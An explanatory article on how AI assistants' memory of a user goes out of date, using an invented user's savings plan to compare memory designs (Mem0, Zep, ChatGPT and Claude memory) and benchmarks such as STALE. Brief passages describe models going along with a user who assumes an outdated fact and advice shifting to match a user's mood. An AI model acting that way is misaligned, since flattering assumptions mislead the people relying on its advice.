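# Keeping AI advice up to date as a user's situation changes

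## How advice goes out of date

AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude can carry information about a person from one conversation to the next, and people use them for advice they follow over weeks or months, such as a budget or a training plan. Over that time, some of the facts behind the advice stop being true because the person changes jobs, hurts an ankle, or passes the date they were preparing for. An assistant that still relies on the old facts gives advice that no longer fits the person's situation. Computer scientists were already studying the abstract problem of how a store of beliefs should change when the world changes in the 1980s, but tests of it on conversational assistants are recent.

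Dana, an invented user, tells an assistant on 2 March that she takes home 3,000 a month, pays 1,100 in rent and spends 1,300 on everything else. The assistant advises her to save the remaining 600 a month, which would come to 7,200 in a year. It also gives her a checklist for a flat viewing on 12 June. On 20 April she says that her Fridays are free now that she works four days a week, but she doesn't mention her pay. She next returns on 1 July.

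By then the savings plan has probably stopped working. If her pay fell in proportion to her days, she takes home 2,400, which just covers her rent and other spending and leaves nothing to save. Her pay may have fallen by less, either because she pays less tax or because her employer fitted the same hours into four days. The flat viewing was nineteen days ago, and the assistant has no record of how it went.

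### Where an assistant's knowledge of a user comes from

An assistant's language model draws on its training, which supplies general knowledge such as how a savings account works, and on its context, which is the text in its input when it writes a reply. *How context affects Claude's performance and cost*, a lesson from Claude's developer, Anthropic, makes this distinction. Dana's rent was not in the training data, so the model can use the figure only if it is in the input.

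The model also keeps nothing between replies. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, tells developers that each text generation request is "independent and stateless", and Anthropic says they must by default send the full conversation history every time. So even within a session (one continuous conversation), the model has Dana's earlier messages only because the surrounding software sends them again. A new session, which may begin days or weeks later, starts without the old transcript unless something adds it.

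The input also has a maximum size, called the context window. Anthropic's *Context windows* gives it as up to a million tokens (words or pieces of words) for the company's current models, roughly three copies of *Moby-Dick*. Dana's few conversations would fit many times over. But in *Graph-Based Personalized Memory for LLM Agents*, Nguyen, Qiu and colleagues (2026) call it impractical to send the full history of a person with years of chats, even with today's large windows. Anthropic also warns that accuracy and recall get worse as the input grows.

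A model can also give an outdated answer when the current fact is in its input. In *When Context Changes*, Guo, Fang and colleagues (2026) gave models conversations and logs in which a value changes partway through, leaving both the old and new values in the input. Even frontier reasoning models sometimes answered with the old value. In open-source models, the researchers could still recover the new value from the model's internal activity while it was giving the old one. In the models they examined in detail, they traced the failure to attention drifting towards outdated values, which a larger context window would not fix.

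Assistants therefore rely on a memory system, software that stores information from past sessions and supplies it to the model in later ones. In the simplest kind, the assistant writes a note during one session, and the software inserts it before the user's first message in the next. ChatGPT's memory system can draw on past chats, saved memories, files and connected apps such as Gmail, though OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* says the system does not keep every detail.

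Once the store grows large, the software also needs retrieval, which selects stored text that seems relevant to the current question and places it in the model's input. "Relevant" usually means similar in meaning, regardless of when the text was written. *Temporal Validity in Retrieval Memory* (2026) gives the example of two notes, one that puts a timeout at 1,800 seconds and another that puts the same timeout at 3,600. They differ by one token, so a similarity search rates them almost equally, and both stay in the store. On four sets of changing facts, such systems gave the outdated value 15–40% of the time when they had to answer. *A-TMA* (2026) makes the general point that a memory can be relevant but no longer current.

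Dana's case is harder than the timeout case. If she asks on 1 July how much to save, her March figures for pay and rent closely match the question. A similarity search could easily miss her remark about Fridays because it looks like a note about scheduling.

### User state and user model

The user state is the set of current facts about a user that are relevant to advice, such as their health, income, location and plans. The user model is what the assistant has stored or inferred about the user. The two can differ, and the assistant can't tell from the user model alone when they do.

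Chao, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *STALE*, write the state down formally. Let *A* be a list of attributes, and let *v*ₜ(*a*) be the value of attribute *a* at time *t*. The state at time *t* is then the whole collection of current values:

*S*ₜ = { *v*ₜ(*a*) : *a* ∈ *A* }

No assistant can observe *S*ₜ directly. Each message gives evidence about a few of the attributes, depending on what the person wanted that day, and between sessions the assistant gets no evidence. Chao and colleagues listed 104 everyday attributes to build their test, including debts, commute, bedtime and allergies, and Dana has given evidence about a handful of them.

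| Attribute | Evidence so far | Reasonable belief on 1 July |
|---|---|---|
| Working days | Four a week (20 April) | Four a week |
| Take-home pay | 3,000 a month (2 March); the four-day week (20 April) | Probably below 3,000, amount unknown |
| Rent | 1,100 a month (2 March) | 1,100, unless she has moved |
| Other spending | 1,300 a month (2 March) | About 1,300, from a figure four months old |
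| Flat viewing | Planned for 12 June | Date has passed, outcome unknown |

A typical user model would be cruder than the right-hand column. It might store "takes home 3,000 a month" and "has Fridays free" as two unrelated notes that both appear current.

Some memory systems mark each fact as active or replaced. This helps, but Deng and Sinchaisri (2026) point out in *Stale, Misattributed, or Late* that a fact can stay active in the store after it stops being true, if the software misses the change. When their software linked every new value to the one it replaced, no outdated value reached the model's input. When it missed even 5% of these links, 10% of inputs contained an outdated value, and the share rose to 37% when it missed 20%. Most facts in their test data change by design, so ordinary use should give lower figures.

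### Three causes of stale facts

A stale fact is a stored fact that was once true and no longer is. Stale facts are easiest to deal with when the user states the change. If Dana had written on 20 April that she now takes home 2,400, the assistant would have had the new value. Even then, the old value can survive, because retrieval may return both or a copy may remain elsewhere. *Transfiver* (2026) warns that a user may correct an entry while a hidden path still carries the old information to the model.

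Dana's remark about Fridays puts the stored pay figure in doubt without mentioning pay. Researchers call it an implicit conflict when a new statement makes a stored fact untrue without denying or mentioning it. In Chao and colleagues' example, a user who cycles to work every day asks months later how to recover from a broken leg. The question doesn't mention cycling, but suggesting a bike route would now be bad advice. In an FAQ quoted in Thurrott's *OpenAI is improving how ChatGPT's memory works* (2026), OpenAI describes an older version of ChatGPT's memory that held both "I'm training for a marathon" and "I sprained my ankle". Catching these conflicts takes common sense about how one part of a person's life affects another. The best of the existing models that Chao and colleagues tested answered 55.2% of their questions correctly.

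Dana's remark is also weaker evidence than a broken leg, because it makes a pay cut likely but not certain. An assistant that replaced 3,000 with 2,400 without saying so would be making a different mistake.

The remaining cause is the passage of time, which can make advice out of date without the user saying anything. *Can Agents Keep Up with Time?* (Su, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a user, Mary, who books a medical check-up for 6 May and returns to the conversation on 5 June to ask how to plan her evening. The record of the booking is still accurate, but the instructions to fast beforehand are now useless, and the assistant doesn't know whether she went, missed it or moved it. OpenAI's *Dreaming*, a June 2026 announcement of a new memory design for ChatGPT, shows a similar failure. A user who is back home in California after a trip to Singapore asks for take-out that is still open,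 and the assistant lists places in Singapore. Neowin's *OpenAI is rolling out a major upgrade to ChatGPT memory* (2026) reports that the score on OpenAI's internal test of accuracy over time rose from 52.2% for the 2025 system to 75.1% for the new one, which still leaves about a quarter of the cases wrong.

Some facts come with a date that shows when they expire, but Dana's rent does not. It could have gone up in May, or she could have taken the flat she went to see. *Generalized Update* (Boutilier, 1995), a theoretical paper on how an artificial agent should change its beliefs, covers this situation with what Boutilier calls a tick of the clock. Time moves on one step and the agent observes nothing, but it should still shift its beliefs according to which events were likely in the meantime. An assistant should therefore be a little less confident in the rent figure in July than in March.

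Two stored statements can also conflict when neither is out of date. Nguyen and colleagues distinguish real change from the correction of an error and from pairs of facts that are each true in a different context. They warn against a blanket rule of keeping the newest statement. *MemConflict* (Tao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) adds the case of a later remark that is false and should not overwrite a stable fact. If Dana says she took home 3,400 in May because of a bonus, that figure is newer than 3,000, but the assistant can learn very little from it about her July pay.

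### Outdated advice and mistaken advice

Whether a change in a user's situation makes advice out of date depends on the advice's premises, that is, the facts it relies on. Dana's pay can change without affecting the checklist for the flat, which never depended on pay. If her rent rose by 100 and her other spending fell by 100, the advice to save 600 would still hold because her total spending would be the same.

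Advice can also have been wrong when the assistant gave it. Suppose Dana says on 1 July that she takes home 2,400. How the assistant should respond depends heavily on why this figure differs from the earlier one. If her pay dropped in April, the March plan was right for March. But if she misread her payslip and her pay was 2,400 all along, she could never afford the plan, and anything she has put aside since came out of money she needed for something else.

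Katsuno and Mendelzon's *On the difference between updating a knowledge base and revising it* (1992) gave this distinction its standard form. An update changes a store of facts because the world has changed, as when a company raises Joe's salary by 5%. A revision takes in new information about a world that has stayed the same. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* shows how the logic differs, using a table that at first holds either a book or a magazine, but not both. Someone who learns that the table held a book at that point should conclude that there is no magazine. Someone who learns that a book was put there later should not conclude this, because the magazine may already have been there.

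One remedy is to attach a date to every fact. If "Dana takes home 3,000, as of 2 March" was true then, it can stay in the record permanently. The error comes from assuming, without saying so, that the March figure still holds in July. Boutilier adds that a single observation may require both kinds of correction, updating for a change and fixing an earlier mistake. In his example, a warehouse agent expects delays because it believes that it is snowing on the road, and then a truck arrives on time. The truck's position has changed, and the belief about snow was probably wrong to begin with. Dana's remark leaves a similar question open because she never said when she switched to four days. If she switched in February and quoted an old payslip in March, the plan was wrong from the start.

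Some mistakes can be found without new information. A plan that has Dana save everything left after ordinary spending leaves no money for a dentist's bill. Someone could have pointed this out on 2 March, even with all her figures correct.

### Consistency with the current facts

Checking whether an assistant contradicts itself is a fair test for questions with fixed answers, but it is misleading in Dana's case. If the assistant told her on 2 March to save 600 a month and repeats that on 1 July, its answers are consistent, but following the advice on a salary of 2,400 would leave her 600 short each month.

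The method should stay the same, but the advice should fit the user's current situation. In March the assistant subtracted rent and other spending from the user's pay. The same calculation leaves 600 on a salary of 3,000 and nothing on 2,400, so the answer changes because the salary did.

People plan around the advice they get, so an assistant should not change its advice without a reason. Doing so may be a sign that it is going along with the user's mood. When new advice differs from old, the assistant should be able to identify the fact that changed or the error that was found. It can do this only if it still has the old advice and the reasons for it.

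To keep its advice up to date, an assistant first has to record facts about the user together with the advice based on them. It then has to recognise changes in what the user says, account for the time between conversations, and work out which facts and advice a change affects. It must also answer questions that assume old facts, and decide when to ask the user, when to update earlier advice and when to withdraw it. Users must be able to see, correct and delete the assistant's lasting record of them, and that record must not bias the advice. The last step is to test the assistant over weeks of conversation.

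## Recording facts about the user and the advice given

If Dana says on 1 July that she now takes home 2,400 a month, the memory system can overwrite the 3,000 she reported in March, keep both figures, or keep both and give the old one an end date. The assistant can work out what she can save now from the new figure alone, but it also needs the old one to explain why it told her to save 600 a month.

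*MINDSET* (Dutta, Tummala and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who moves from Delhi to Mumbai. The answer to "Where do I live?" is now Mumbai, and the answer to "Where did I live before?" is Delhi. A system that overwrites Delhi can't answer the second question, and one that keeps both cities with no dates and no link between them may get the first wrong. If the user later says "I stay in Delhi when visiting family", neither answer changes, even though that statement is the newest.

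### How each design treats the old value

The simplest design sends the model every earlier message with each new question instead of keeping a separate store, so the model receives both of Dana's pay figures in the order she gave them. This loses nothing, but the model has to work out which figure is current every time it answers, and it can get this wrong, as the tests in *When Context Changes* showed.

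Retrieval over raw text keeps the same messages but sends only a few of them to the model. The software splits past conversations into chunks, stores the chunks unchanged, and searches them when the user asks something. Nothing marks the March figure as replaced, and a search may return it without the July one. In 2025 the software developer Simon Willison found that Claude's memory used two search tools of this kind, one that looked for relevant past conversations and one that listed recent ones, optionally within a date range.

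Other systems use a language model to extract individual facts and store them. *Mem0* (Chhikara, Khant and colleagues, 2025) describes one built for developers adding memory to their own assistants. After each exchange, a model read the two newest messages, the ten before them and a summary of the conversation, then wrote out the facts to keep. For each new fact, the software retrieved the ten most similar stored facts. The model then chose whether to add the new fact, use it to extend an old one, delete an old one that it contradicted, or do nothing. Dana's new pay figure of 2,400 contradicts the earlier 3,000, so the model would be expected to delete the 3,000, leaving no record that her pay had changed. Chhikara and colleagues also built a graph version that kept outdated facts and marked them as invalid.

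Mem0 has since stopped overwriting and deleting stored facts, and now only adds new ones. Mem0's *Introducing The Token-Efficient Memory Algorithm* (2026) explains that overwriting sometimes erased key details of the original fact, and that deleting sometimes removed information users needed later. When a user moves from New York to San Francisco, both cities now stay in the store, and the search is supposed to rank the current one higher, according to Mem0's developer guide, *Platform*.

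The old version dealt with conflicts when it stored new information, while the new version leaves them until it answers a question. A wrong deletion is permanent, whereas a wrong ranking spoils only one answer, although the system can repeat the mistake whenever the subject comes up. On LongMemEval, a 500-question test of memory across many conversations, Mem0 reports that accuracy on facts that had changed rose from 79.5% to 93.6%. The company rebuilt its search at the same time, so stopping deletion may explain only part of the gain. On BEAM, a test with conversations of a million tokens, the new version scored 35.7% at resolving contradictions, its lowest result in any category at that length.

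Some designs keep the old fact and still settle the conflict early. *Personalized State-Transition-Aware Memory for Clinical Agents* (2026) mentions one called TOKI, which resolves contradictions and moves the overridden facts to an audit record. The best-documented example is Zep, a commercial memory service. Rasmussen, Paliychuk and colleagues (2025), in *Zep*, explain how its engine, Graphiti, handles a message:

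1. It stores the original message with the time the user sent it.
2. A model extracts the people, places and things in the message, and the facts that connect them.
3. A model compares each new fact with related facts already in the graph.
4. If the two contradict each other, the software ends the old fact at the date when the new one became true.

The old fact stays in the graph, linked to the message it came from. Zep also passes the dates to the assistant's model, so its input would show that Dana took home 3,000 from March to July and has taken home 2,400 since.

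When two facts conflict, Graphiti always treats the newer one as current. That works for a pay cut, but a single month with a bonus could wrongly replace the recorded pay of 3,000. Dutta and colleagues built a more cautious system, which replaces a value only if the user signals a change or repeats the new value. Until then, it records a single conflicting statement as an exception. The system is much more complex than an ordinary search over raw text but did only slightly better on LongMemEval's 78 questions about changed facts, answering 54 correctly against 50.

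A model can also keep its own notes in files. Anthropic's *Memory tool*, a guide for developers, describes a folder that Claude checks before it starts a task, with commands to view, create, edit, rename and delete files. In the guide's example, Claude replaces "Favorite color: blue" with "Favorite color: green", so the file no longer shows that the answer used to be blue. Claude could write "green, previously blue", but the tool doesn't require it to. Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents* describes a version for businesses that also logs every change, shows which session a memory came from, and lets developers restore a memory's earlier contents.

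The remaining design is background synthesis, in which a separate process reads past conversations and rewrites a summary of the user. The old value is kept only if the new summary mentions it. In OpenAI's example, "You're going to Singapore in July" becomes "You went to Singapore in July 2026", which keeps the trip and corrects the tense. Dutta and colleagues warn that a summary can obscure when a fact applied or why it changed. A summary saying that Dana "takes home 2,400" would be accurate, but the assistant couldn't use it to explain its March advice without going back to the original chat.

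*MEME* (2026) tested how well six memory systems keep the past values of facts that change. In each of 100 conversation histories of about 35,000 tokens, a simulated user changed some facts three times, and the assistant then had to list all the values in order. Every system ran on the same small model, GPT-4.1 mini. *MEME* also tested that model with the whole history and no memory system.

| System | Full histories recalled | Cost per conversation history |
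|---|---|---|
| Whole history in the input | 69% | $0.16 |
| Keyword search over raw text | 16% | $0.04 |
| Search by meaning over raw text | 46% | $0.03 |
| Mem0 | 43% | $0.11 |
| Graphiti | 4% | $0.55 |
| One text file that the model edits | 77% | $0.05 |
| A set of topic articles that the model compiles | 27% | $1.39 |

Graphiti is built to keep history but recalled almost none of it, while a single text file, which the model can freely overwrite, did best. Graphiti scored only 3% on repeating a single fact that had never changed, so the information wasn't reaching the answer, and its dates had little to do with the failure. A stronger model might have done better, but an end date on an old fact doesn't help if retrieval doesn't find the fact. All the systems did far worse when a change in one fact should have altered another.

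### When a fact was true and when the system recorded it

Most memory systems attach a date to what they store, usually the date of the message. *Time and Space* (2026) points out that a timestamp on a memory does not give the period in which a fact was true. Database designers have long distinguished between valid time, when a fact was true in the world, and transaction time, when the database had it on record. Zep's documentation has used marriage as an example. A couple marries on one date, and Zep records the marriage on another. If they divorce, there is also a date for the divorce and a date when Zep records it.

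Suppose Dana says on 1 July that her pay fell to 2,400 on 1 April. The record would then look like this:

| Take-home pay | True from | True until | Recorded on | Marked as replaced on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 2 March or earlier | 1 April | 2 March | 1 July |
| 2,400 | 1 April | – | 1 July | – |

The "true" columns show that Dana's pay was 2,400 on 15 May. The other two columns show that the assistant had 3,000 on record that day. If it had repeated the savings advice on 15 May, the advice would have been wrong, but it would have followed from everything Dana had told it about her pay. Graphiti's *Temporal model* makes the same distinction between what the system had on record on a given date and what was true then.

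The two clocks also make it possible to tell outdated advice from advice that was wrong from the start. If Dana had misread her payslip and always taken home 2,400, the record would show no period in which 3,000 was true, but it would still show that the assistant had relied on 3,000 from 2 March until 1 July.

Niksarli and Baheti (2026), in *A Graph-Native Bitemporal Memory Store for Conversational AI Agents*, write each period as an interval that includes its start and excludes its end. A value holds at time *t* if

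*from* ≤ *t* < *until*

and an empty "until" means that the period is still open. On 1 April, then, Dana's pay is 2,400 and only 2,400. Their system gives each fact a permanent identity and attaches every version of its value to that identity, so an update never destroys an old version. But an update fills in only the date when the record changed, and leaves the old value's "true until" date empty. If someone asked this system what was true on 15 May and didn't also specify which state of the record to use, both of Dana's pay figures would match.

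The dates are often guesses. In examples from Zep's *Facts*, Zep gives the fact "Bob works at Acme" a start date of 15 May because the message was sent that day, although Bob may have worked there for ten years. If the sender had written that Bob started a week earlier, Zep would have used 8 May. Dana's remark on 20 April would probably likewise get a start date of 20 April, even if she had switched to four days in February. An accurate record would show that she was working four days by 20 April and that the start date is unknown.

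### The memory of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini

OpenAI began testing memory in ChatGPT in February 2024 and launched it that April. Willison's *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT* explained at the time that the model had a tool called "bio" for writing notes, which the software put into the input of later conversations. In Axios' *ChatGPT keeps having more memories of you* (2025), Christina Wadsworth Kaplan, who led personalisation at OpenAI, compared the memory feature to a notebook. OpenAI's *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT* (2024) told users that memories "aren't linked to specific conversations", so no one could trace a note back to its source to check it.

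OpenAI gives two reasons for moving away from these saved notes. First, ChatGPT wrote them only during a conversation, usually only after a strong cue such as "remember I'm traveling to Singapore in July", so it forgot everything else. Second, the notes tended to go out of date.

In April 2025 OpenAI added a background process, which it calls dreaming, that reads past chats and builds memories from them without the user asking. OpenAI kept the saved notes, and dreaming captured some of what they missed. Paying users got the full version, and in June 2025 free users got a lighter one that drew on recent conversations.

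OpenAI now says that this first version of dreaming was never good enough to work without the notes. The system it launched on 4 June 2026 uses dreaming alone and was meant to deal with stale and incorrect memories across hundreds of millions of users and several years of chats. In the FAQ that Thurrott quotes, the company says the old notes had relied on users to update them by hand. OpenAI also cut the computing needed to serve free users to about a fifth, and only then was it practical to offer them the new system.

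The Decoder's *ChatGPT now saves narrative dossiers about you* describes ChatGPT's new memory as a prose profile divided into areas such as work and travel, rather than a list of facts. On OpenAI's test of recalling facts about the user, the score rose from 41.5% in 2024 to 67.9% in 2025 and 82.8% in 2026. Prose makes it harder to keep advice current, because a sentence has no separate place for a source, an end date or a status. OpenAI's help page lists version history as a control for the older saved memories, but not for the new summary. Past chats remain unless the user deletes them, so the evidence for an old value usually survives after the summary changes.

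Anthropic has made the opposite change to Claude's memory. According to mythos.one, a third-party site, the earlier memory was a summary of the user's chats that updated every 24 hours, and the new one is a set of separate entries grouped by category. McNeal (2026) reports in *Claude Cowork will now remember your conversations with chat* that since August 2026 Claude has added to its memory during a chat instead of waiting for it to end. If Dana reports her new pay in the morning, Claude should have it in a chat that afternoon.

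Claude can edit its memory entries, so an old value may disappear when a new one replaces it. Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context* explains that Claude can also search past conversations, where it may still find the old value. Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it* lists immigration status and criminal history among the things Claude does not store. There are good privacy reasons for this, but a change in immigration status can make earlier advice about jobs or benefits wrong, and Claude's memory will have no entry to update.

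Less is publicly known about Google's Gemini. The company Glasp wrote that in April 2026 Gemini kept an automatic profile that users couldn't see, which would be a form of background synthesis. But the same post promoted Glasp's own product, and it is weak evidence for how Gemini works now.

### The fields of a fact record

A usable record needs the value, its source, and whether the user stated it or the assistant inferred it. It also needs the dates, an estimate of how long the fact will last, and a status. Without the distinction between stated and inferred, an assistant that works out 2,400 from Dana's four-day week could later treat its own estimate as something she had said. This is her record on 1 July, before she says anything new:

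| Value | Source | Stated or inferred | True from | Expected to last | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takes home 3,000 a month | Her message of 2 March | Stated | Unknown; by 2 March | Until her job, hours or tax change | In doubt since 20 April |
| Takes home about 2,400 a month | The 3,000 figure and her message of 20 April | Inferred | Unknown | Until she gives a figure | Unconfirmed |
| Works four days a week | Her message of 20 April | Stated | Unknown; by 20 April | Until her hours or job change | Current |
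| Pays 1,100 rent | Her message of 2 March | Stated | Unknown; by 2 March | Until she moves or the rent changes | Probably current |
| Spends 1,300 on everything else | Her message of 2 March | Stated | Unknown; by 2 March | A few months | Needs checking |
| Has a flat viewing on 12 June | Her message of 2 March | Stated | By 2 March | Until 12 June | Date passed, outcome unknown |

In Dana's case, the assistant stored each fact on the day she mentioned it, so the message date is also the recording date. A system that imports old emails or bank statements would need a separate column for the recording date.

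Expected duration is the hardest field to fill in, because people often mention dates that don't mark when a fact stops being true. If Dana says she hopes to move by August and hasn't moved by then, she still wants to move in September. The viewing, however, has a fixed day, so the record of it can expire. Zep announced in *More accurate fact validity dates* that its software no longer marks a fact as invalid because of a soft deadline, and that it now treats a plan as valid from the day the user states it.

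### A record of advice and its premises

Many memory systems were designed around what the user says. Niksarli and Baheti store only the user's messages, on the assumption that the assistant can generate its own replies again. This assumption fails when the assistant needs to know what it advised before the user's situation changed. If it recalculates Dana's savings on 1 July with pay of 2,400, it finds that she can't save anything, but it can't tell from this that she has been trying to put aside 600 a month since March. In Niksarli and Baheti's small test, the system found the right material for only two of ten questions about what the assistant had said.

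Mem0 had the same weakness and fixed it. Its new version gives the assistant's statements, including recommendations, the same weight as the user's, and Mem0 reports that accuracy on questions about them rose from 46.4% to 98.2%. An assistant built on it could probably tell Dana that it had advised her to save 600 a month. To know whether that advice still holds, though, it also needs the premises:

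| | Savings plan | Viewing checklist |
|---|---|---|
| Advice | Save 600 a month to reach 7,200 in a year | What to check when viewing the flat |
| Given | 2 March | 2 March |
| Premises | Takes home 3,000; pays 1,100 rent; spends 1,300 on everything else; all three stay the same for twelve months | The viewing takes place on 12 June |
| Calculation | 3,000 − 1,100 − 1,300 = 600; 600 × 12 = 7,200 | None |
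| Expected to last | One year | Until 12 June |
| Has she followed it? | Unknown | Unknown |
| Status on 1 July | In doubt since 20 April, because her pay is | Expired |

With this record, software can find all the advice that relies on Dana's pay as soon as the pay figure is in doubt.

No deployed product appears to be documented as keeping a record that links its advice to the facts behind it. Mem0 comes closest, because it stores recommendations. The entries shown in Mem0's guide contain text, categories and the times of creation and last update. They also have a general-purpose field where a developer could list the facts behind a recommendation, though the guide doesn't suggest doing so. Zep, described by Rasmussen and colleagues, keeps links in both directions between each fact and the message it came from. An advice record would need similar links between each fact and the advice that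 relies on it.

A separate record is useful even though the old transcript contains both the advice and Dana's figures, because the assistant would have to search for her savings plan to find them. On 20 April she was talking about her Fridays, and nothing in that conversation would have prompted such a search. The transcript may also leave out premises that nobody stated, such as the assumption that her pay would stay the same for a year. The assistant is in the best position to list those when it gives the advice.

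## Recognising a change from what the user says

A record that links Dana's savings plan to her pay only helps if the memory system detects when the pay figure may be out of date. Usually its only evidence is what she says, and she may mention a change without thinking of it as one.

### Stated changes

Statements such as "I no longer cycle to work" or "actually, I now take home 2,400" show that an old value no longer holds, and often supply the new one. The system still has to find the stored fact that the statement refers to and decide how the two relate. StateGraph, a research system described in *A State Change Is Local, Its Consequences Are Not* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), sorts each pair of statement and stored fact into one of seven classes: consistent, duplicate, update, explicit conflict, implicit invalidation, temporary exception or uncertain.

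Changes are easier to recognise when the user states them explicitly. *TRACE* (Xiong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested an extra layer of checks on what an assistant remembers when it returns to a task. The checks raised accuracy by 18 to 28 percentage points when the assistant had to infer the change, but brought no consistent gain over ordinary storage when the history stated each replacement outright.

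Searching for telltale wording works poorly when users don't state a change. In *When Personal Memory Has No Single Answer* (2026), a word-matching detector found only 18.1% of the memory stores that contained a conflict. Two statements can conflict without sharing any words or containing a "not".

### Implicit conflict

Chao and colleagues define an implicit conflict with two conditions. Let *m*ₒ be an old message that supports a value *v*ₒ(*a*) for some attribute *a*, let *m*ₙ be a new message, and let *K* be general knowledge about the world. The first condition is that the new message and general knowledge together imply that the old value no longer holds:

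*K*, *m*ₙ ⊨ ¬*v*ₒ(*a*)

The second is that after *m*ₒ, the user never openly denies the old value, corrects it or marks it as out of date, even in *m*ₙ.

In the example of the cyclist who breaks a leg, the attribute is the commute and its old value is "by bike". Anyone who knows what a broken leg does can work out that the user can't bike to work for now, which meets the first condition. The user has said nothing more about cycling, which meets the second. If they had added "so no cycling for a while", this would have been a stated change.

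The broken leg changes one attribute, the user's health, and so undermines another, their commute. Chao and colleagues call this a propagated conflict. In a co-referential conflict, both messages concern the same attribute, as when a user says they live in Seattle and later mentions signing a lease and setting up utilities in Portland. Propagated conflicts should be harder to spot, because nobody states the link between the two attributes.

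New messages vary considerably in how firmly they imply a change. In another of their examples, a user who has got used to life in Portland later finds a bark scorpion in their boot, driven indoors by relentless dry heat. The intended conclusion, that the user no longer lives in Portland, is a reasonable guess, but they could also be on a long visit to Arizona.

### The STALE test

Chao and colleagues built STALE to measure how well assistants handle these conflicts. One language model wrote an everyday fact about an invented person, and another wrote a later remark that undermined the fact without mentioning it. A further check removed pairs that were implausible, too obvious or not really in conflict, and the researchers reviewed and edited the rest by hand. This left 400 scenarios, half of each type. The researchers placed each pair of messages in a history of 50 sessions and about 150,000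 tokens, and filtered the other sessions so that only the later remark changed the fact.

Each scenario comes with three questions, which makes 1,200 in all. For a user with a leg in a cast, they look like this:

- **A direct question:** does the user still commute to the office by bike?
- **A request that assumes the old fact:** since the user enjoys their daily bike commute, can you recommend a new scenic route?
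- **An ordinary request:** I have a meeting at the office tomorrow morning, so what is the best way to get there?

The ordinary request is closest to real use. It mentions neither the bike nor the leg, but a good answer still has to take the leg into account.

In the table, the first figure in each pair is for conflicts within one attribute and the second is for conflicts between two attributes. The memory systems all ran on GPT-4o-mini, an older small model, so the last row is their baseline.

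| System | Direct question | Request assuming the old fact | Ordinary request | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 92% / 69% | 30% / 14% | 71% / 55% | 55.2% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76% / 42% | 4% / 3.5% | 39% / 23% | 31.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 35% / 9% | 2% / 2% | 29% / 17% | 15.7% |
| LightMem | 52.5% / 21.5% | 1% / 0.5% | 23.5% / 7.5% | 17.8% |
| Mem0 | 17% / 3.5% | 1% / 0% | 22% / 6.5% | 8.3% |
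| Zep | 10% / 3% | 0% / 1% | 19% / 3% | 6.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini, no memory system | 30% / 9.5% | 0% / 0% | 11% / 1.5% | 8.7% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro was the best of the existing models by a wide margin. When the change concerned a single attribute, it answered 92% of the direct questions correctly but resisted only 30% of the requests that assumed the old fact. It could often tell that a fact was out of date and still go along with a user who assumed it was true. Other tests have studied this failure in more depth. When changes crossed from one attribute to another, it resisted only 14% of such requests. Mem0 and Zep did no better overall than the model they were built on.

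A language model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, graded the answers. Its grades matched human ones on 95.8% of the 240 answers that Chao and colleagues checked. Where the grades differed, the model was usually stricter. It rejected 7 of the 42 answers to ordinary requests that people accepted, and accepted none that people rejected. The scores for ordinary requests may therefore be a little low. Gemini 3.1 Pro dates from February 2026, and newer models may well do better.

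### Why the new information did not change the answer

The assistant may have got these scores because it never found the new message. Chao and colleagues checked this for LightMem, the best of the existing memory systems. LightMem stores summaries of conversations grouped by topic and later merges related entries.

LightMem had two chances to handle each case correctly. The first came when the new message arrived and the system looked up the three most similar entries in its store. These included the old fact in 60.5% of cases, but the system identified only 3.3% of those old entries as needing an update. The rest stayed in the store unchanged, alongside the new information.

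The second chance came when the user asked something. The 20 retrieved entries included the new information for 77.5% of the direct questions and 67.8% of the ordinary requests. Even when they did, LightMem failed 56.1% of the direct questions and 78.6% of the ordinary requests. It failed 99.0% of the requests that assumed the old fact.

One user had moved from Seattle to Austin. LightMem answered "Austin" when asked directly where the user lived, but it still gave Seattle neighbourhood resources when asked for them. For that request, the old Seattle entry ranked first in retrieval and the best Austin entry ranked tenth.

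Models that read the whole history have a similar weakness. Chao and colleagues measured attention, roughly how strongly a model draws on each part of its input, in two Qwen models. When the models processed the session with the new fact, they drew only weakly on the session with the old one, so there was little sign that they connected the two before a question came up. Correct answers tended to go with more attention to the new session relative to the old, but this correlation doesn't show that attention caused the failures.

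### Deciding when the information arrives

If conflicts go unresolved in storage and the answering model doesn't resolve them either, one remedy is to force a decision at write time, the moment the system stores the new information. Chao and colleagues built a prototype called CUPMem that works this way:

1. A model picks out the parts of a session that bear on the user's current situation and turns them into updates, such as "has a broken leg".
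2. The system gathers stored facts that the update could undermine. It looks in the same area of the user's life, in other areas that common sense suggests, and in a limited selection from everywhere else. A broken leg belongs under health and mobility, but it also sends the system to routine and transport.
3. A model gives each of these facts one of four labels: keep, stale, replace or unknown.
4. When the user asks something, the answering model may rely only on facts that are still current. It can see stale facts as history.

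"Keep" leaves a fact as it is. "Stale" archives it, and "replace" archives it and puts a new value in its place. "Unknown" applies when the old value is no longer safe to use and there is no reliable new one. The system then blocks the old value from being used as a premise. A memory system that can only add, change or delete facts cannot represent this block.

With CUPMem, GPT-4o-mini's accuracy on STALE rose from 8.7% to 68.0%. Averaged over the two types of conflict, the largest gain was on requests that assumed the old fact, where accuracy rose from zero to 78% for changes within one attribute and 75% for changes between two. On ordinary requests, it reached only 32% and 43% respectively, compared with 71% and 55% for Gemini 3.1 Pro without a memory system. Marking the bike commute as stale stops the assistant from recommending a cycle route, but the assistant still has to take the user's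 leg injury into account when asked how to get to a meeting.

The weak base model probably explains part of that shortfall. Xiong and colleagues later ran CUPMem with a much larger model, Qwen3.5-122B, on 60 of the scenarios with changes between attributes. It scored 75% on ordinary requests and 80.6% overall. These scores can't be compared directly with the original ones, because the researchers had recast the scenarios so that an assistant leaves a shared task, four others change things, and it comes back. Gemini 3 Flash scored 70.3% in this setting with one of the simpler methods, whereas Gemini 3.1 Pro had averaged 46% on this type of conflict in the original.

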